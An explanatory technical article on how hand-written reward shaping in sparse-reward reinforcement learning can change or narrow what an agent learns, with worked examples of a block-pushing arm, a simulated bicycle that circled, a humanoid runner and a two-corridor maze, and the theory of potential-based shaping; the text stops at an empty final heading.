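# How hand-designed reward shaping biases and narrows learning in sparse-reward reinforcement learning

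## Sparse rewards, shaping terms and three ways they can go wrong

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions produce the most reward, without being shown correct answers. A designer writes a reward function that assigns numbers to events, and a learning algorithm adjusts the program's behaviour to maximise the total. In many robotics and navigation tasks, the natural reward function gives a reward only when the program completes the task, so the program has almost nothing to learn from at the start. Designers therefore add intermediate rewards, a practice called reward shaping. These rewards reflect the designer's assumptions about how to do the task, and those assumptions can change or narrow what the program learns.

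### Learning from reward

Suppose a robot arm must push a block across a table to a mark. The learning program is the agent, and everything it acts on (the arm, the table, the block) is its environment. At each time step the agent receives the state, a description of the current situation. Here the state gives the positions and speeds of the gripper and the block, and the position of the mark. The agent picks an action, such as a small movement of the gripper. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a single number, the reward. A policy is a rule that assigns each state an action, or a probability for each action, and training changes the policy. An episode is one attempt from start to finish.

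The Farama Foundation's *Push*, a public version of this task, simulates a seven-jointed arm with its gripper locked shut. Each episode lasts 50 steps, or two seconds, with the arm acting 25 times a second. The block starts at least 10 cm from the gripper, the mark appears at a random spot nearby, and the block counts as delivered when it is less than 5 cm from the mark.

Training aims at the return, which is the sum of all future rewards with later ones scaled down:

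G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how quickly rewards lose value with delay. A reward 100 steps away keeps about 37% of its value at γ = 0.99 but less than 1% at γ = 0.95. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return, so which policies are optimal depends on the reward and the discount.

Many algorithms work through Q-values. The Q-value Q(s, a) is an estimate of the return that follows from taking action a in state s and acting well from then on. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, corrects the estimate after every step:

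Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s′ is the new state, the maximum is over the actions a′ available there, and α is a small learning rate. The bracket is the difference between the estimate of the step's value after taking it and the old estimate. Value therefore spreads backwards from the reward. The push that delivers the block gains value first, and the push before it gains value on later attempts.

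An agent that always took the action with the highest Q-value would never find out whether another was better, so it must also explore. A common method is to take a random action a small fraction of the time and the highest-valued action otherwise. This strays only a step or two from what the agent already does, so the agent may not find a solution that requires a long departure from its current behavior.

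### Why a sparse reward is hard to learn from

A sparse reward keeps its default value except when the agent completes the task, or in other rare cases. For the block, the simplest version gives 1 on the step that brings the block to the mark, which ends the episode, and 0 on every other step. The Farama Foundation uses a variant that gives −1 whenever the block is off the mark and 0 whenever it is on it, and the episode always runs for 50 steps. In both versions, an attempt that misses by a centimetre scores the same as one in which the arm never touches the block.

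A sparse reward is attractive because it stays close to the task metric, the measure by which the designer will judge the trained agent, such as the share of episodes in which the block arrives. But an agent acting at random may almost never receive it. Suppose success needs ten particular moves in a row, and the agent has four to choose from each time. Random play then succeeds with probability (1/4)¹⁰, or once in 1,048,576 attempts. At two seconds each, that many attempts take 24 days of continuous running. After 100,000 attempts, the agent has about a 91% chance of having received no reward. If the task needs twenty moves, the probability of success on each attempt falls to about one in a trillion.

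Until the first success, the agent has nothing to learn from. If all Q-values start at 0 and every reward is 0, the bracketed term in the update is 0 and the estimates don't change. Devidze (2024) makes the more general point in *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* that an agent that receives no reward signal cannot update its parameters and keeps acting at random until it receives a nonzero reward. Even then, it must work out which of a long series of actions deserves the credit.

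The one-in-a-million figure applies when only one sequence works, but in real tasks more than one usually does. Many different pushes will move a block to its target, for example. Given the ranges from which the Farama simulation draws its starting positions, the block also starts within 5 cm of the target by chance in about 7% of episodes. The agent receives the reward in those episodes but learns very little about pushing from them.

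### Adding a shaping term

A shaping term F is a reward that the designer adds to the task's own reward r in order to guide learning. The agent trains on the sum:

r′ = r + F

All three quantities can depend on the state, the action and the next state. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) describes the agent as training on the sum while the designer still evaluates it on the original reward alone. Every problem below arises because these two rewards differ. A reward is called dense if it gives informative feedback at most steps, usually because it contains shaping terms.

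For the block task, one common choice is the negative distance to the goal:

F = −c · d(block, mark)

With the distance d in metres and the weight c set to 1, the agent receives a penalty of 0.20 per step when the block is 20 cm from the mark and 0.10 when it is 10 cm away, so moving the block closer immediately improves the reward. The dense version of the Farama task uses this distance to replace the sparse reward rather than add to it. Bahrpeyma uses the word "shaping" only for terms added to the original reward. A replacement still fits the formula if F is the difference between the new reward and the old one, and it introduces the designer's assumptions in the same way, so the distinction matters more for the theory than for the practical risks.

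Because this distance runs from the block to the mark, it stays constant until the gripper moves the block, so an arm that has not yet found the block gets no more guidance than before. A designer who notices this may add a second distance, from the gripper to the block, with its own weight.

The other common form pays bonuses for subgoals:

F = b₁ when the gripper first touches the block, b₂ when the block first gets halfway to the mark, and 0 otherwise

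Bonuses for events are common. *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026) gives the example of Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game that is used to test teams of agents and has such bonuses built in.

Each of these terms reflects an assumption about how the task should be solved. A designer who rewards reducing the distance to the mark assumes that nearer is always better. One who rewards reducing the distance from gripper to block assumes that the arm should go straight to the block, but a gripper that starts between the block and the mark must first go around to the block's far side to push it toward the mark. Here, "designer bias" means such assumptions, carried into training by the reward, and not statistical bias.

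Designers have good reasons to accept the risk. Paolo (2022), in *Learning in Sparse Rewards settings through Quality-Diversity algorithms*, points out that an agent with a very sparse reward may never receive any, which makes learning a good policy impossible. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) similarly argues that an agent often needs dense signals to discover a sparse objective within a practical amount of training. Paolo also cites a large-scale success, OpenAI's agent for the video game Dota 2, which reached superhuman play with a shaped reward.

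However, designers sometimes lack the knowledge they need to write a good shaping term. Paolo gives the example of a search-and-rescue robot. Rewarding it for each person it finds is simple, but the reward is extremely sparse. Rewarding it for getting closer to people would require knowing their positions in advance, which would make the search unnecessary.

The opposite view is that a sparse reward is worth its drawbacks. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) argues that sparse rewards are simple to specify and leave room for solutions nobody foresaw, and that each added shaping component gives the policy something new to exploit. Its example is Move 37, an unexpected move by the Go program AlphaGo, which the survey credits to a reward that did not prescribe how to play. But this is limited evidence for other tasks, because when a Go program plays against itself,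 one side wins every game, so every game ends with a reward. A robot arm practising alone might never receive a reward, so it may learn nothing without shaping, even if shaping biases what it learns.

### When the added term changes the best policy

The plainest failure is that the agent learns exactly what the reward asks for, and this is no longer the task. Suppose the block task pays 1 on delivery, which ends the episode, and has no step limit. The designer, hoping to encourage contact, adds 0.02 for every step on which the gripper touches the block short of the mark. With γ = 0.99, leaning on the block forever is worth

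0.02 + 0.02γ + 0.02γ² + … = 0.02 / (1 − 0.99) = 2

Delivering the block is worth at most 1 from the moment of delivery and ends the contact bonuses, so the best policy under r′ is to touch the block and never deliver it. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) describes the general pattern, in which repeated per-step bonuses can favour longer episodes or delayed endings.

Giving each bonus only once prevents this accumulation, but according to the same paper, a one-time milestone bonus can still change which path scores highest. Suppose the direct push takes 20 steps, and the designer gives a one-time bonus of 0.3 when the block crosses the centre of the table. The direct push misses the centre and scores about 0.83 after discounting, while a 30-step route that crosses the centre on the tenth step scores about 1.02. The agent still delivers the block but takes longer, which a designer who checks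 only the success rate will not notice.

Potential-based shaping avoids this failure. It gives each state a score and adds the discounted change in that score to the reward, which leaves the optimal policy unchanged (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999, *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*). Hand-written distance terms and event bonuses often do not have this form.

When shaping has changed the optimum, training records show the return under r′ rising while the task metric stalls or falls, and more training or a better algorithm widens the gap. Another fairly direct check is to take any policy known to do the task, even a clumsy hand-written one, and score it under r′. If the learned policy fails at the task but scores higher, r′ ranks a failing policy above a successful one.

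### When exploration goes the wrong way

A shaping term can leave the right policy on top and still keep the agent from finding it. Put a low wall between the block and the mark, with the block against the wall and 10 cm from its target. Use the distance term with c = 1, keep the reward of 1 for delivery, limit the episode to 50 steps, and ignore discounting. There are three behaviours to compare:

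- Holding the block against the wall costs 0.10 a step, for a total of −5.0.
- Taking the block round the wall in 20 steps, at an average distance of 15 cm, costs 3.0 and earns 1, for a total of −2.0.
- Starting round the wall and then coming back scores below −5.0, because the block spends part of the episode further from the mark.

The full detour is clearly best, so the added term has not made failure the better option. But every partial detour scores worse than staying put, and an agent that explores by making small changes to its current behaviour will mostly try partial detours. Holding the block against the wall is a local optimum, a behaviour that no small change improves even though a very different one would do better. Over-constrained exploration is the more general problem, in which the reward confines the agent to so few behaviours that it rarely or never tries the better ones.

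Potential-based shaping is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy, but not to make the agent learn faster. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2003) that a potential-based term has the same effect on a Q-learning agent as a different set of starting Q-values. If the starting values are below the true optimal values, the agent may need time exponential in the number of states and actions to reach the goal even once. If they are above, the time is only polynomial in an environment without randomness, because each action the agent tries turns out worse than its estimate and the agent moves on to others. A University of Queensland textbook notes that potential-based shaping may either increase or decrease the time an agent takes to learn.

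This failure leaves different records from a changed optimum. The return under r′ and the task metric level off together, both too low. Runs that differ only in their random seeds may split into two groups, one that stumbled on the detour and one that did not. A known successful policy scores higher than the learned one under r′ (−2.0 against −5.0 in the example), whereas under a changed optimum it would score lower. An agent that starts training from the successful policy should tend to keep it, whereas under a changed optimum training would pull it away. A low plateau alone is weak evidence, because a weak algorithm or a programming error also produces one. It is stronger evidence if the same algorithm, with a different reward or no shaping, gets past the point where the shaped agent got stuck.

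### When a reward fits only one setting

Designers usually arrive at a shaping term by trial and error, changing weights until training succeeds. The resulting reward works for one algorithm, one set of parameters and one layout, and it may depend on details that nobody thought of as part of the reward. For example, with the contact bonus of 0.02 and γ = 0.95, leaning on the block forever is worth 0.02 / 0.05 = 0.4, which is less than the 1 for delivery, so the best policy is to deliver the block as fast as possible. A designer working at that discount would find the bonus harmless and perhaps helpful. Someone else who trains with the same reward at γ = 0.99 gets an arm that never finishes. Similarly, the distance term depends on the layout, because it guides the arm well on an open table but traps it once there is a wall.

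This failure has two versions, which need different tests. A brittle policy works in the conditions it was tuned for but fails when the layout, starting state or dynamics change, such as when the block is heavier or the table more slippery. The designer can detect this by running the trained policy, without further training, in conditions not used in training. Reward overfitting is a fault in the reward, which the designer has tuned to one learning algorithm or setting so closely that it works poorly with others. To detect it, the designer must train again from scratch with the same reward and a different algorithm, discount factor or environment. In both cases, the task metric is high in the setup used for tuning and drops in others.

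The shaping term may not be the cause of the drop, since policies trained on sparse rewards can also be brittle. Liu, Summa and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning*, list several reasons why a training reward is an imperfect proxy for the real objective, including human biases, limited data, modelling errors and shifts in conditions. To isolate the designer's contribution, an experiment has to vary the reward and hold everything else fixed.

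A setting can also change within a single training run, because the agent changes. Bahrpeyma observes that guidance useful early on may become less informative, or need revision, as the policy develops. In the block task, a penalty on the distance between gripper and block helps an arm that has not yet learned to approach the block. Later, the same penalty lowers a more skilled arm's reward when it backs off to correct a crooked push.

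## A simulated bicycle that circled instead of reaching its goal

*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes an early and much-cited case in which shaping changed the best policy. An agent had to learn to balance a simulated bicycle, and then to ride it to a goal without falling. Randløv and Alstrøm trained it with Sarsa(λ), a relative of Q-learning that keeps a fading record of recent actions and spreads each correction over them. When they rewarded progress towards the goal in the second task, the agent rode in circles.

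### Balancing, then steering

Randløv's *Learning Macro-Actions in Reinforcement Learning* describes a balancing task with a sparse reward. The agent received −1 when the bicycle fell and 0 at every other step, with a discount factor of γ = 0.99. Its state included the angle and angular velocity of the handlebars, and the bicycle's tilt angle, angular velocity and angular acceleration. Each of its nine actions combined a torque on the handlebars with a shift of the rider's weight. The agent had to keep the bicycle upright for 1,000 seconds, long enough to travel 2.8 km.

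The agent learned to balance from the falls alone. Randløv's *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* (1998; Danish for "How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?") reports that an agent fell about 500 times on average before it could balance. In the first 151 attempts of one run, the longest ride was 7 metres. Cook's *It Takes Two Neurons To Ride a Bicycle* (2004) gives a higher figure for the 1998 work, 1,700 practice rides, and describes the trained rider as still looking rather drunk.

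An untrained rider falls in every attempt, so a penalty for falling is easy to learn from. But an agent that can only just balance will hardly ever reach a distant goal by accident, so Randløv and Alstrøm added a reward for riding towards the goal, with no penalty for riding away. The bicycle circled its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres. In their words, "such behavior was actually rewarded by the reinforcement function". At the speed of the balancing task, a lap of that size takes between 45 and 112 seconds. The bicycle is rewarded for getting closer to the goal during roughly half of each lap and receives no penalty for moving away during the other half.

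Ng and colleagues discussed the bicycle case a year later. They also reported a similar problem with a soccer robot, an example that *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) retells. The robot's designers rewarded it for touching the ball, and it learned to stand next to the ball and vibrate, because each new contact earned another reward.

Cook had several such problems with his own simulated bicycle. His controller was simpler than a full learning agent. It simulated the results of pushing the handlebars left, pushing them right or leaving them alone, and picked whichever scored best. When he rewarded staying upright, the bicycle nearly stopped and balanced by spinning its handlebars in circles. When he rewarded speed, it swooped from side to side, because each swoop briefly made it faster. When he rewarded riding straight, it rode perfectly straight and immediately fell, because a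 bicycle has to turn to catch a fall. He considered weighting these rewards against each other, but remarked that the question would then become how long people took to learn to program the controller.

### What a lap is worth

The circling is easy to reproduce with made-up numbers. Suppose each step closer to the goal earns 0.1, each step away earns nothing, and reaching the goal earns 1 and ends the episode. The goal is ten steps away and γ = 0.99. A bicycle that alternates between one step closer and one step back, forever, collects

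0.1 + 0.1γ² + 0.1γ⁴ + … = 0.1 / (1 − 0.9801) ≈ 5.03

Riding straight to the goal earns ten progress rewards and then the goal reward on the tenth step:

0.1(1 + γ + … + γ⁹) + γ⁹ ≈ 0.96 + 0.91 = 1.87

Larger loops change the first figure somewhat, depending on where in the loop the bicycle starts, but the average stays near 5. (*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* describes the circling bicycle's reward as infinite, which is true only without discounting.)

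With these numbers, an agent that rode nine steps towards the goal and then shuttled back and forth just short of it would collect about 5.41, more than it would get by circling at the start. If the real rewards were similar, the Copenhagen agent found a loop that earned reward but missed a better one.

One fix is to increase the goal reward. With these numbers, any goal reward above about 4.9 makes riding to the goal the best choice from every distance. That threshold depends on the discount factor and is about 50 at γ = 0.999. The harm done by the contact bonus in the block task also depends on the discount factor.

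### Paying for the change in a score

Potential-based shaping, the repair that Ng and colleagues proposed, needs no such tuning. If Φ(s) is the score, or potential, of state s, the added reward for each step is:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The potential could be higher the closer the bicycle is to the goal. Moving closer would then raise the score and moving away would lower it, so riding in a loop would add nothing overall.

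The proof takes a few lines. Suppose a policy leads the agent through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The shaping terms add this to its return:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contributes γΦ(s₁) and the second takes it away. The second contributes γ²Φ(s₂) and the third takes that away. A sum that cancels in this manner is said to telescope, and after T steps only its two ends are left:

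γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If γ is below 1, the potential is bounded, and the task never ends, the first part shrinks to zero as T grows. That leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy's return from that start shifts by the same amount, so the ranking of policies and the differences between their returns stay the same. Liu and colleagues write the result for a random start, where the shift is minus the average potential of the starting states.

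A poorly chosen potential that gives high scores to the wrong states may slow the agent down, but it can't change which policy is best. The potential may even change during training, as *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes, so a designer can revise a poor one.

For the bicycle, let Φ be −0.1 times the number of steps to the goal. The start, ten steps away, has a potential of −1, and the goal has a potential of 0. Moving from ten steps away to nine gives a shaping reward of 0.99 × (−0.9) + 1 = 0.109, and moving back gives −0.09. After discounting, one such loop adds up to 0.0199, and an endless series of loops adds up to 1, which equals −Φ(s₀). Riding straight to the goal gives the same total shaping reward of 1, plus the goal reward.

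| Reward | Endless circling | Ten-step ride to the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Goal reward only | 0 | 0.91 |
| With 0.1 for each step closer | 5.03 | 1.87 |
| With potential-based shaping | 1.00 | 1.91 |

Circling still earns 1 in the last row, but this is harmless because every other policy, including standing still, earns the same amount.

Ng and colleagues also proved that the potential-based form is necessary for a general guarantee. For any shaping term that depends on the state, the action and the next state but can't be derived from a potential, there is some environment and task reward for which adding the term gives a worse policy the highest return. So a designer who wants a guarantee without knowing anything about the environment or the task reward has to use a potential. (Multiplying the whole reward by a positive number is also safe, but adds no guidance.) Other shaping terms can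 still be safe in particular tasks. For example, the plain progress reward is safe at γ = 0.99 if the goal is worth 5, but the designer has to know enough about the task to work that out.

In 2001, Lagoudakis and Parr trained an agent on the same bicycle problem in *Model-Free Least Squares Policy Iteration*, using a reward close to the potential-based form. They placed the goal 1 km away, with the bicycle initially pointing at right angles to it, and based the shaping reward on the net change in distance, so moving away from the goal was penalized as much as moving toward it was rewarded. Their successful policies usually reached the goal after riding about 1 km in total, nearly the shortest possible route. They also used a different learning algorithm and a second shaping term for the bicycle's tilt, so the comparison with the 1998 experiment doesn't isolate the effect of penalizing movement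 away from the goal. Lagoudakis and Parr expressed "slight unease" about how much shaping and adjusting they had needed. To check that shaping alone didn't explain the success, they reran some experiments with an agent that considered only the immediate reward, and it crashed at once every time.

### When the episode ends

The proof above assumed that the task never ends. Most training runs in episodes, and when an episode stops after T steps, the leftover term γᵀΦ(s_T) does not shrink to zero. It depends on the agent's final state, and therefore on its policy. Grzes (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, solves this by giving a potential of zero to every state where an episode can end.

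A small example shows what happens otherwise. A bicycle is one step from the goal, and beside the goal is a ditch. Either one ends the episode. Reaching the goal earns 1 and riding into the ditch earns nothing. The designer has scored states by how near they are to the goal, which gives both the bicycle's position and the ditch a potential of 2. The designer remembers to set the goal itself to 0 but forgets about the ditch. With γ = 0.99, the two choices are worth:

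- Goal: 1 + 0.99 × 0 − 2 = −1
- Ditch: 0 + 0.99 × 2 − 2 = −0.02

The best policy is now to ride into the ditch. Setting the ditch's potential to 0 as well lowers its value to −2, so the goal's value is correctly higher, by 1.

The condition is easy to miss because the original theorem doesn't need it when γ is below 1. The theorem assumes that an agent that has finished stays in a final state forever and keeps receiving shaping rewards there. In the ditch, these would be 0.99 × 2 − 2 = −0.02 at every later step. Their discounted total is −1.98, which brings the total for the ditch down to −2. If the simulator stops the episode at the ditch, the agent never receives those penalties.

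Even a constant bonus can cause this problem. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko (2025) point out that adding the same number c to every reward is potential-based shaping with Φ = c/(γ − 1) in every state. This makes no difference in an endless task, but if reaching the goal ends the episode, the bonus can make it better for the agent never to reach the goal, as the contact bonus did for the block.

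Müller and Kudenko apply the zero rule to time limits too, so the potential must be zero when training cuts an episode off after a fixed number of steps. Bahrpeyma warns that if a program learns the potential, the designer has to set it to zero explicitly at the end of an episode, since learning won't necessarily do so.

*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) deliberately breaks the rule that potentials must be zero at the end of an episode. It considers a task whose only reward is at the goal. With zero final potentials, every failed episode from a given start has the same return, no matter how close to the goal the agent finished. Keeping the final potentials gives nearer failures a higher return, which provides a lasting push toward the goal. However, the best policy may change. That may be a reasonable trade when the agent would otherwise never succeed,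 but it gives up the guarantee that is the main reason to use a potential, which is that the best policy stays the same.

### Potential-based rewards on a humanoid

For years, most tests of potential-based reward shaping used grid worlds and other small problems, while people who trained robots mostly kept rewarding desirable states directly. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (Jeon, Heim and colleagues, 2023) compared the two approaches on a simulation of the MIT Humanoid, a two-legged robot, learning to run. The agent controlled ten leg joints. The basic reward encouraged it to follow speed and turning commands and penalized things like jerky movement and excessive torque.

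They added three common shaping terms to the basic reward: one for keeping the torso upright, one for holding the body 0.60 m above the ground, and one for keeping the leg joints straight and symmetrical. The robot received each term in full at every step in the direct version, but only the change in each term from one step to the next in the potential-based version. They trained each version ten times, along with a version without shaping, and compared the results on the basic reward alone.

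Potential-based shaping sped up learning only marginally. All three versions reached similar performance within 1,000 rounds of training, although the unshaped robot tended to run with its legs turned inward, which seemed to hurt its performance in fast turns. Final results varied less with potential-based shaping, with a variance of 0.95 compared with 1.91 for direct shaping and 2.03 for no shaping.

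The larger difference appeared when Jeon and colleagues varied the weight of one shaping term at a time, from a tenth to ten times its tuned value. Performance changed far less with potential-based terms than with direct ones. When direct terms were weighted heavily, the robot satisfied them at the expense of running. The upright-torso term did the most harm, because a running body naturally leans into turns and rocks back and forth. Even at the tuned weights, the directly shaped robot ran at an average height of 0.596 m, almost exactly the 0.60 m the designers had picked by hand, while the robot with potential-based shaping settled at 0.639 m and scored slightly better on the basic reward.

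Jeon and colleagues found that training became unstable with the discount inside the shaping term, so they set γ to 1 there and kept 0.99 for the return, which means their experiment did not quite test the theorem. The bicycle shows the kind of trouble the discount can cause. At 200 steps from the goal, the potential used above gives a reward of 0.299 for a step closer and 0.101 for a step away, so an agent that has only tried retreating is rewarded for it. This doesn't change the best policy, but it makes the rewards confusing early in training.

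Because the two discounts differ, the sum no longer telescopes completely. Over an endless run, the remainder equals the direct shaping term at 1 − 0.99, or 1%, of its weight. This slightly violates the guarantee, and it probably also explains much of the insensitivity to weights, since multiplying a potential-based term by ten raises the remainder to only 10% of one full-strength direct term. The experiment is good evidence that potential-based rewards are easier to tune, at least for this simulated robot and these three terms.

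Progress rewards that penalize retreat have since been used on physical robots, though not always in a form the theorem covers. *Reinforcement Learning from Real-Robot Interaction without High-Quality State Estimates* (2026) trains a real soccer robot with rewards for reducing the distance from robot to ball and from ball to goal. The robot often loses sight of the ball, and a bad position estimate could produce a large false reward, so these rewards apply only while it tracks the ball continuously. After a successful dribble, the designers also remove the penalty for falling behind the ball as it rolls towards the goal.

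Both exceptions are sensible, but they break the cancellation. In principle, a robot could approach with the ball in view, back away with it out of view, and collect the same approach reward again. The reward also includes a penalty for every step, a term for facing the ball and a bonus of 10 for a goal, which all make such a loop less attractive. Whether they are enough to outweigh the repeated approach reward depends on the relative sizes of the terms, as it did for the bicycle.

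### How long the agent takes to find the best policy

The theorem doesn't limit how long an agent may take to find the best policy, and Müller and Kudenko show that the search can be slow even with the most informative potential. They set Φ(s) to the highest return obtainable from s, which Ng and colleagues had suggested approximating. Every optimal action then earns a shaped reward of zero and every other action earns less, so the agent can in principle tell optimal actions from the others by looking one step ahead.

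The test used a 25-by-25 grid with the start and goal in opposite corners. An agent whose Q-values started at 0 learned quickly, although its performance took much longer to settle. Agents whose Q-values started at 1 or −1 had not converged after 100,000 steps. Starting at 1, an agent has to try every action, possibly several times, before it can identify the best. If the values start at −1, a mediocre action that the agent happens to try early looks better than anything untried, so the agent repeats it until a random move leads to something better.

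A potential affects a Q-learning agent like a change in its starting estimates, so Müller and Kudenko propose adding a constant to the potential to compensate for poor ones. Because the potential must stay at zero in states where episodes end, the constant can't be added there. As a result, it can draw the agent toward every ending, including the bad ones, or drive it away from all of them, including the goal.

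## Distance to the goal in a maze

The distance term that trapped the block behind a wall is also the obvious shaping term for navigation. In this example, a maze has two parallel corridors, each six cells long and one cell wide. A wall separates them everywhere except at the right-hand end. The goal is at the left end of the lower corridor, and the agent starts in the upper one. At each step it tries to move up, down, left or right, and it stays where it is if a wall blocks the move. The table gives the straight-line distance from each cell to the goal, rounded to whole cells.

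| Column | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper corridor | 1 (dead end) | 1 | 2 | 3 (start) | 4 | 5 |
| Lower corridor | 0 (goal) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The goal is 3 cells away, behind the wall. If the agent goes left, the distance falls to 2, then to 1, and stays there. The route around the wall starts to the right and takes eight moves, with distances of 4, 5, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0.

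### How the time limit changes the best policy

Suppose first that the reward for each step is minus the agent's distance to the goal after that step, and that the episode ends at the goal or after 20 steps. An agent that walks left and waits at the wall gets −2 for the first step and −1 for each of the other 19, for a total of −21. An agent that takes the detour gets −24, so the best policy is to wait at the wall.

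With a limit of N steps, waiting scores −(N + 1), so the two behaviours tie at 23 steps and the detour scores higher with any longer limit. A designer who raises the limit from 20 steps to 30 just to give the agent more time therefore also changes the best policy from waiting to taking the detour.

The detour is still hard to find with the longer limit. With 30 steps, waiting at the wall scores −31 and taking the detour scores −24, but an agent that goes right as far as the turn and then comes back to wait at the wall scores −43. Waiting is now a local optimum, as holding the block against the wall was.

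Training agents on the largest single reward in an episode instead of the sum, as in *To the Max* (2024), removes the dependence on the time limit. In this maze, the largest reward is −1 for waiting and 0 for the detour, whatever the limit. A partial detour still earns no more than waiting, so the agent still has to find the whole detour.

### The right optimum, rarely tried

Potential-based shaping also corrects the optimum. In this example, the potential Φ is minus the distance, except that it is zero wherever the episode ends, including at the time limit. With no discount and the sparse reward of 1 for reaching the goal still in place, the shaping reward for each step is the reduction in distance. By the policy-invariance theorem, these shaping rewards must total 3 for every policy. Waiting at the wall scores 3, with 2 from the walk and 1 from the last step, when the potential goes from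 −1 to 0. The detour scores 4 because it also earns the goal reward, so it is the best policy under any time limit that allows eight moves.

But the agent still has to find it. The first two moves to the right each earn a shaping reward of −1. The third move, down through the opening, earns 0, while going back left would earn 1. Suppose the agent takes the action with the highest shaping reward 90% of the time and picks one of the four actions at random the other 10%. It then makes each of these three moves with probability 0.1 × ¼ = 0.025, and all three in a row with probability 0.025³, or once in 64,000 tries. An agent that moves entirely at random makes all three with probability 0.25³, or once in 64, so the shaping has made the start of the correct route a thousand times less likely. If the route had begun with six such moves, the odds would have been about one in 4 billion with shaping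 and one in 4,096 with random moves.

After the third move, every step towards the goal earns 1, so an agent that gets through the opening will probably reach the goal.

These odds hold only while the agent's value estimates still follow the shaping signal. With more practice, the agent learns that it can recover the penalty for a step to the right by stepping left again. Its estimates for the two directions then become equal, and the shaping no longer favors either one. How quickly the agent then finds the opening depends on its value estimates for cells it hasn't tried.

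### Shaping as a choice of starting estimates

Wiewiora made this connection exact by comparing two Q-learning agents. The shaped agent receives potential-based shaping and starts with some set of Q-values. The unshaped agent receives only the task's own reward, but each of its starting Q-values is higher by the potential Φ(s) of the state. Both have the same experience: in state s they take action a, receive reward r and arrive in s′. The shaped agent corrects its estimate in proportion to

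r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

The unshaped agent's estimates are Q + Φ, so its correction is in proportion to

r + γ max [Q(s′, a′) + Φ(s′)] − Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

Φ(s′) is the same for every action a′, so moving it outside the maximum makes the two lines identical. The two sets of estimates initially differ by Φ and receive the same correction at each update, so they still differ by Φ throughout training.

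Within any one state, the gap is the same for every action, so both agents rank the actions in the same order. The usual rules for choosing actions depend only on the differences between Q-values in a state, so the two agents behave identically under any of them. These rules include always taking the best action, occasionally taking a random one, and softmax, which picks better actions with higher probability. The result extends to related algorithms, including the one used to train the bicycle agent.

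In the maze, a shaped agent whose Q-values start at 0 behaves like an unshaped agent whose Q-values start at minus the distance to the goal. The true value of every cell is 1, because the agent can reach the goal from anywhere and there is no discount. All the starting estimates are therefore pessimistic, meaning too low.

At the dead end, the agent's estimate for waiting is −1. Waiting earns 0 and leaves the agent in a cell worth −1, so this estimate never falls. It changes only on the last step of an episode, when it rises. The estimate for going down through the opening starts at −5 and stays there until the agent has explored the cells beyond.

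Wiewiora warned that in this situation the search for the goal can take exponential time. The warning draws on *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* (Koenig and Simmons, 1996). Earlier work had concluded that an agent with no prior knowledge needs at least exponential time to search for a goal, even when nothing in the environment is random. Koenig and Simmons proved that the search becomes tractable with a simple change, either penalising the agent for every action or changing its starting values.

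The penalty also works in the maze. Suppose every step gives a reward of −1, the goal no longer gives 1, and the potential stays the same. The true value is now minus the number of moves to the goal, which is −8 at the start and −11 at the dead end. The potential gives −3 and −1. It was pessimistic before, but now it is optimistic or exactly right in every cell, because a straight line is never longer than the real route. Waiting at the dead end gives a reward of −1 and leads back to a cell worth −1, for a total of −2, so the estimate for waiting falls from its starting value of −1. It keeps falling as the agent waits, until another action looks better, so the agent's experience corrects the designer's error about distance.

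### Shifting the potential by a constant

The constant that Müller and Kudenko add to the potential spares designers who use neural networks from having to choose the starting Q-values, which is difficult. If Q₀ is the starting estimate and r the reward on an ordinary step, they first compute

b = (1 − γ)Q₀ − r

and then add b/(γ − 1) to the potential of every state where the episode can't end. For example, if the estimates start at −1, ordinary steps earn nothing and γ = 0.95, then b is −0.05 and the potential rises by 1 everywhere. The aim is for the agent's first try at an action to raise its estimate if the action led to a higher potential, and not otherwise. (With a discount, very small changes in potential can still push the estimate the wrong way.)

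Müller and Kudenko tested the shift on a 25-by-25 grid with a potential based on the number of moves to the goal. They initialized the Q-values to −1, 0 or 1 and trained each combination five times. When the only reward was at the goal, the agent found the best policy within 250,000 steps only if the shift matched the initial Q-values.

When every step cost 1, some runs with the matching shift learned very quickly and others did not learn at all. This happened because, at γ = 0.95, the shift lowers every potential by 20, so any step that ends the episode earns a shaping reward of around 20, even if the episode ends only because time ran out. Some agents went back and forth at a place where an earlier episode had timed out.

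The grid in this experiment had no walls, so the agent could reach the goal just by following the potential. The two-corridor maze meets Müller and Kudenko's conditions without any shift. A step that reduces the distance raises the estimate, a step away lowers it, and waiting leaves it unchanged. The agent therefore follows the potential into the dead end. A matching shift is the right choice when the designer has reason to trust the potential. If the potential may be misleading, it is safer to start with optimistic estimates, which make the agent check it, although the agent then spends longer checking even an accurate potential.

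### Straight-line and shortest-path potentials compared

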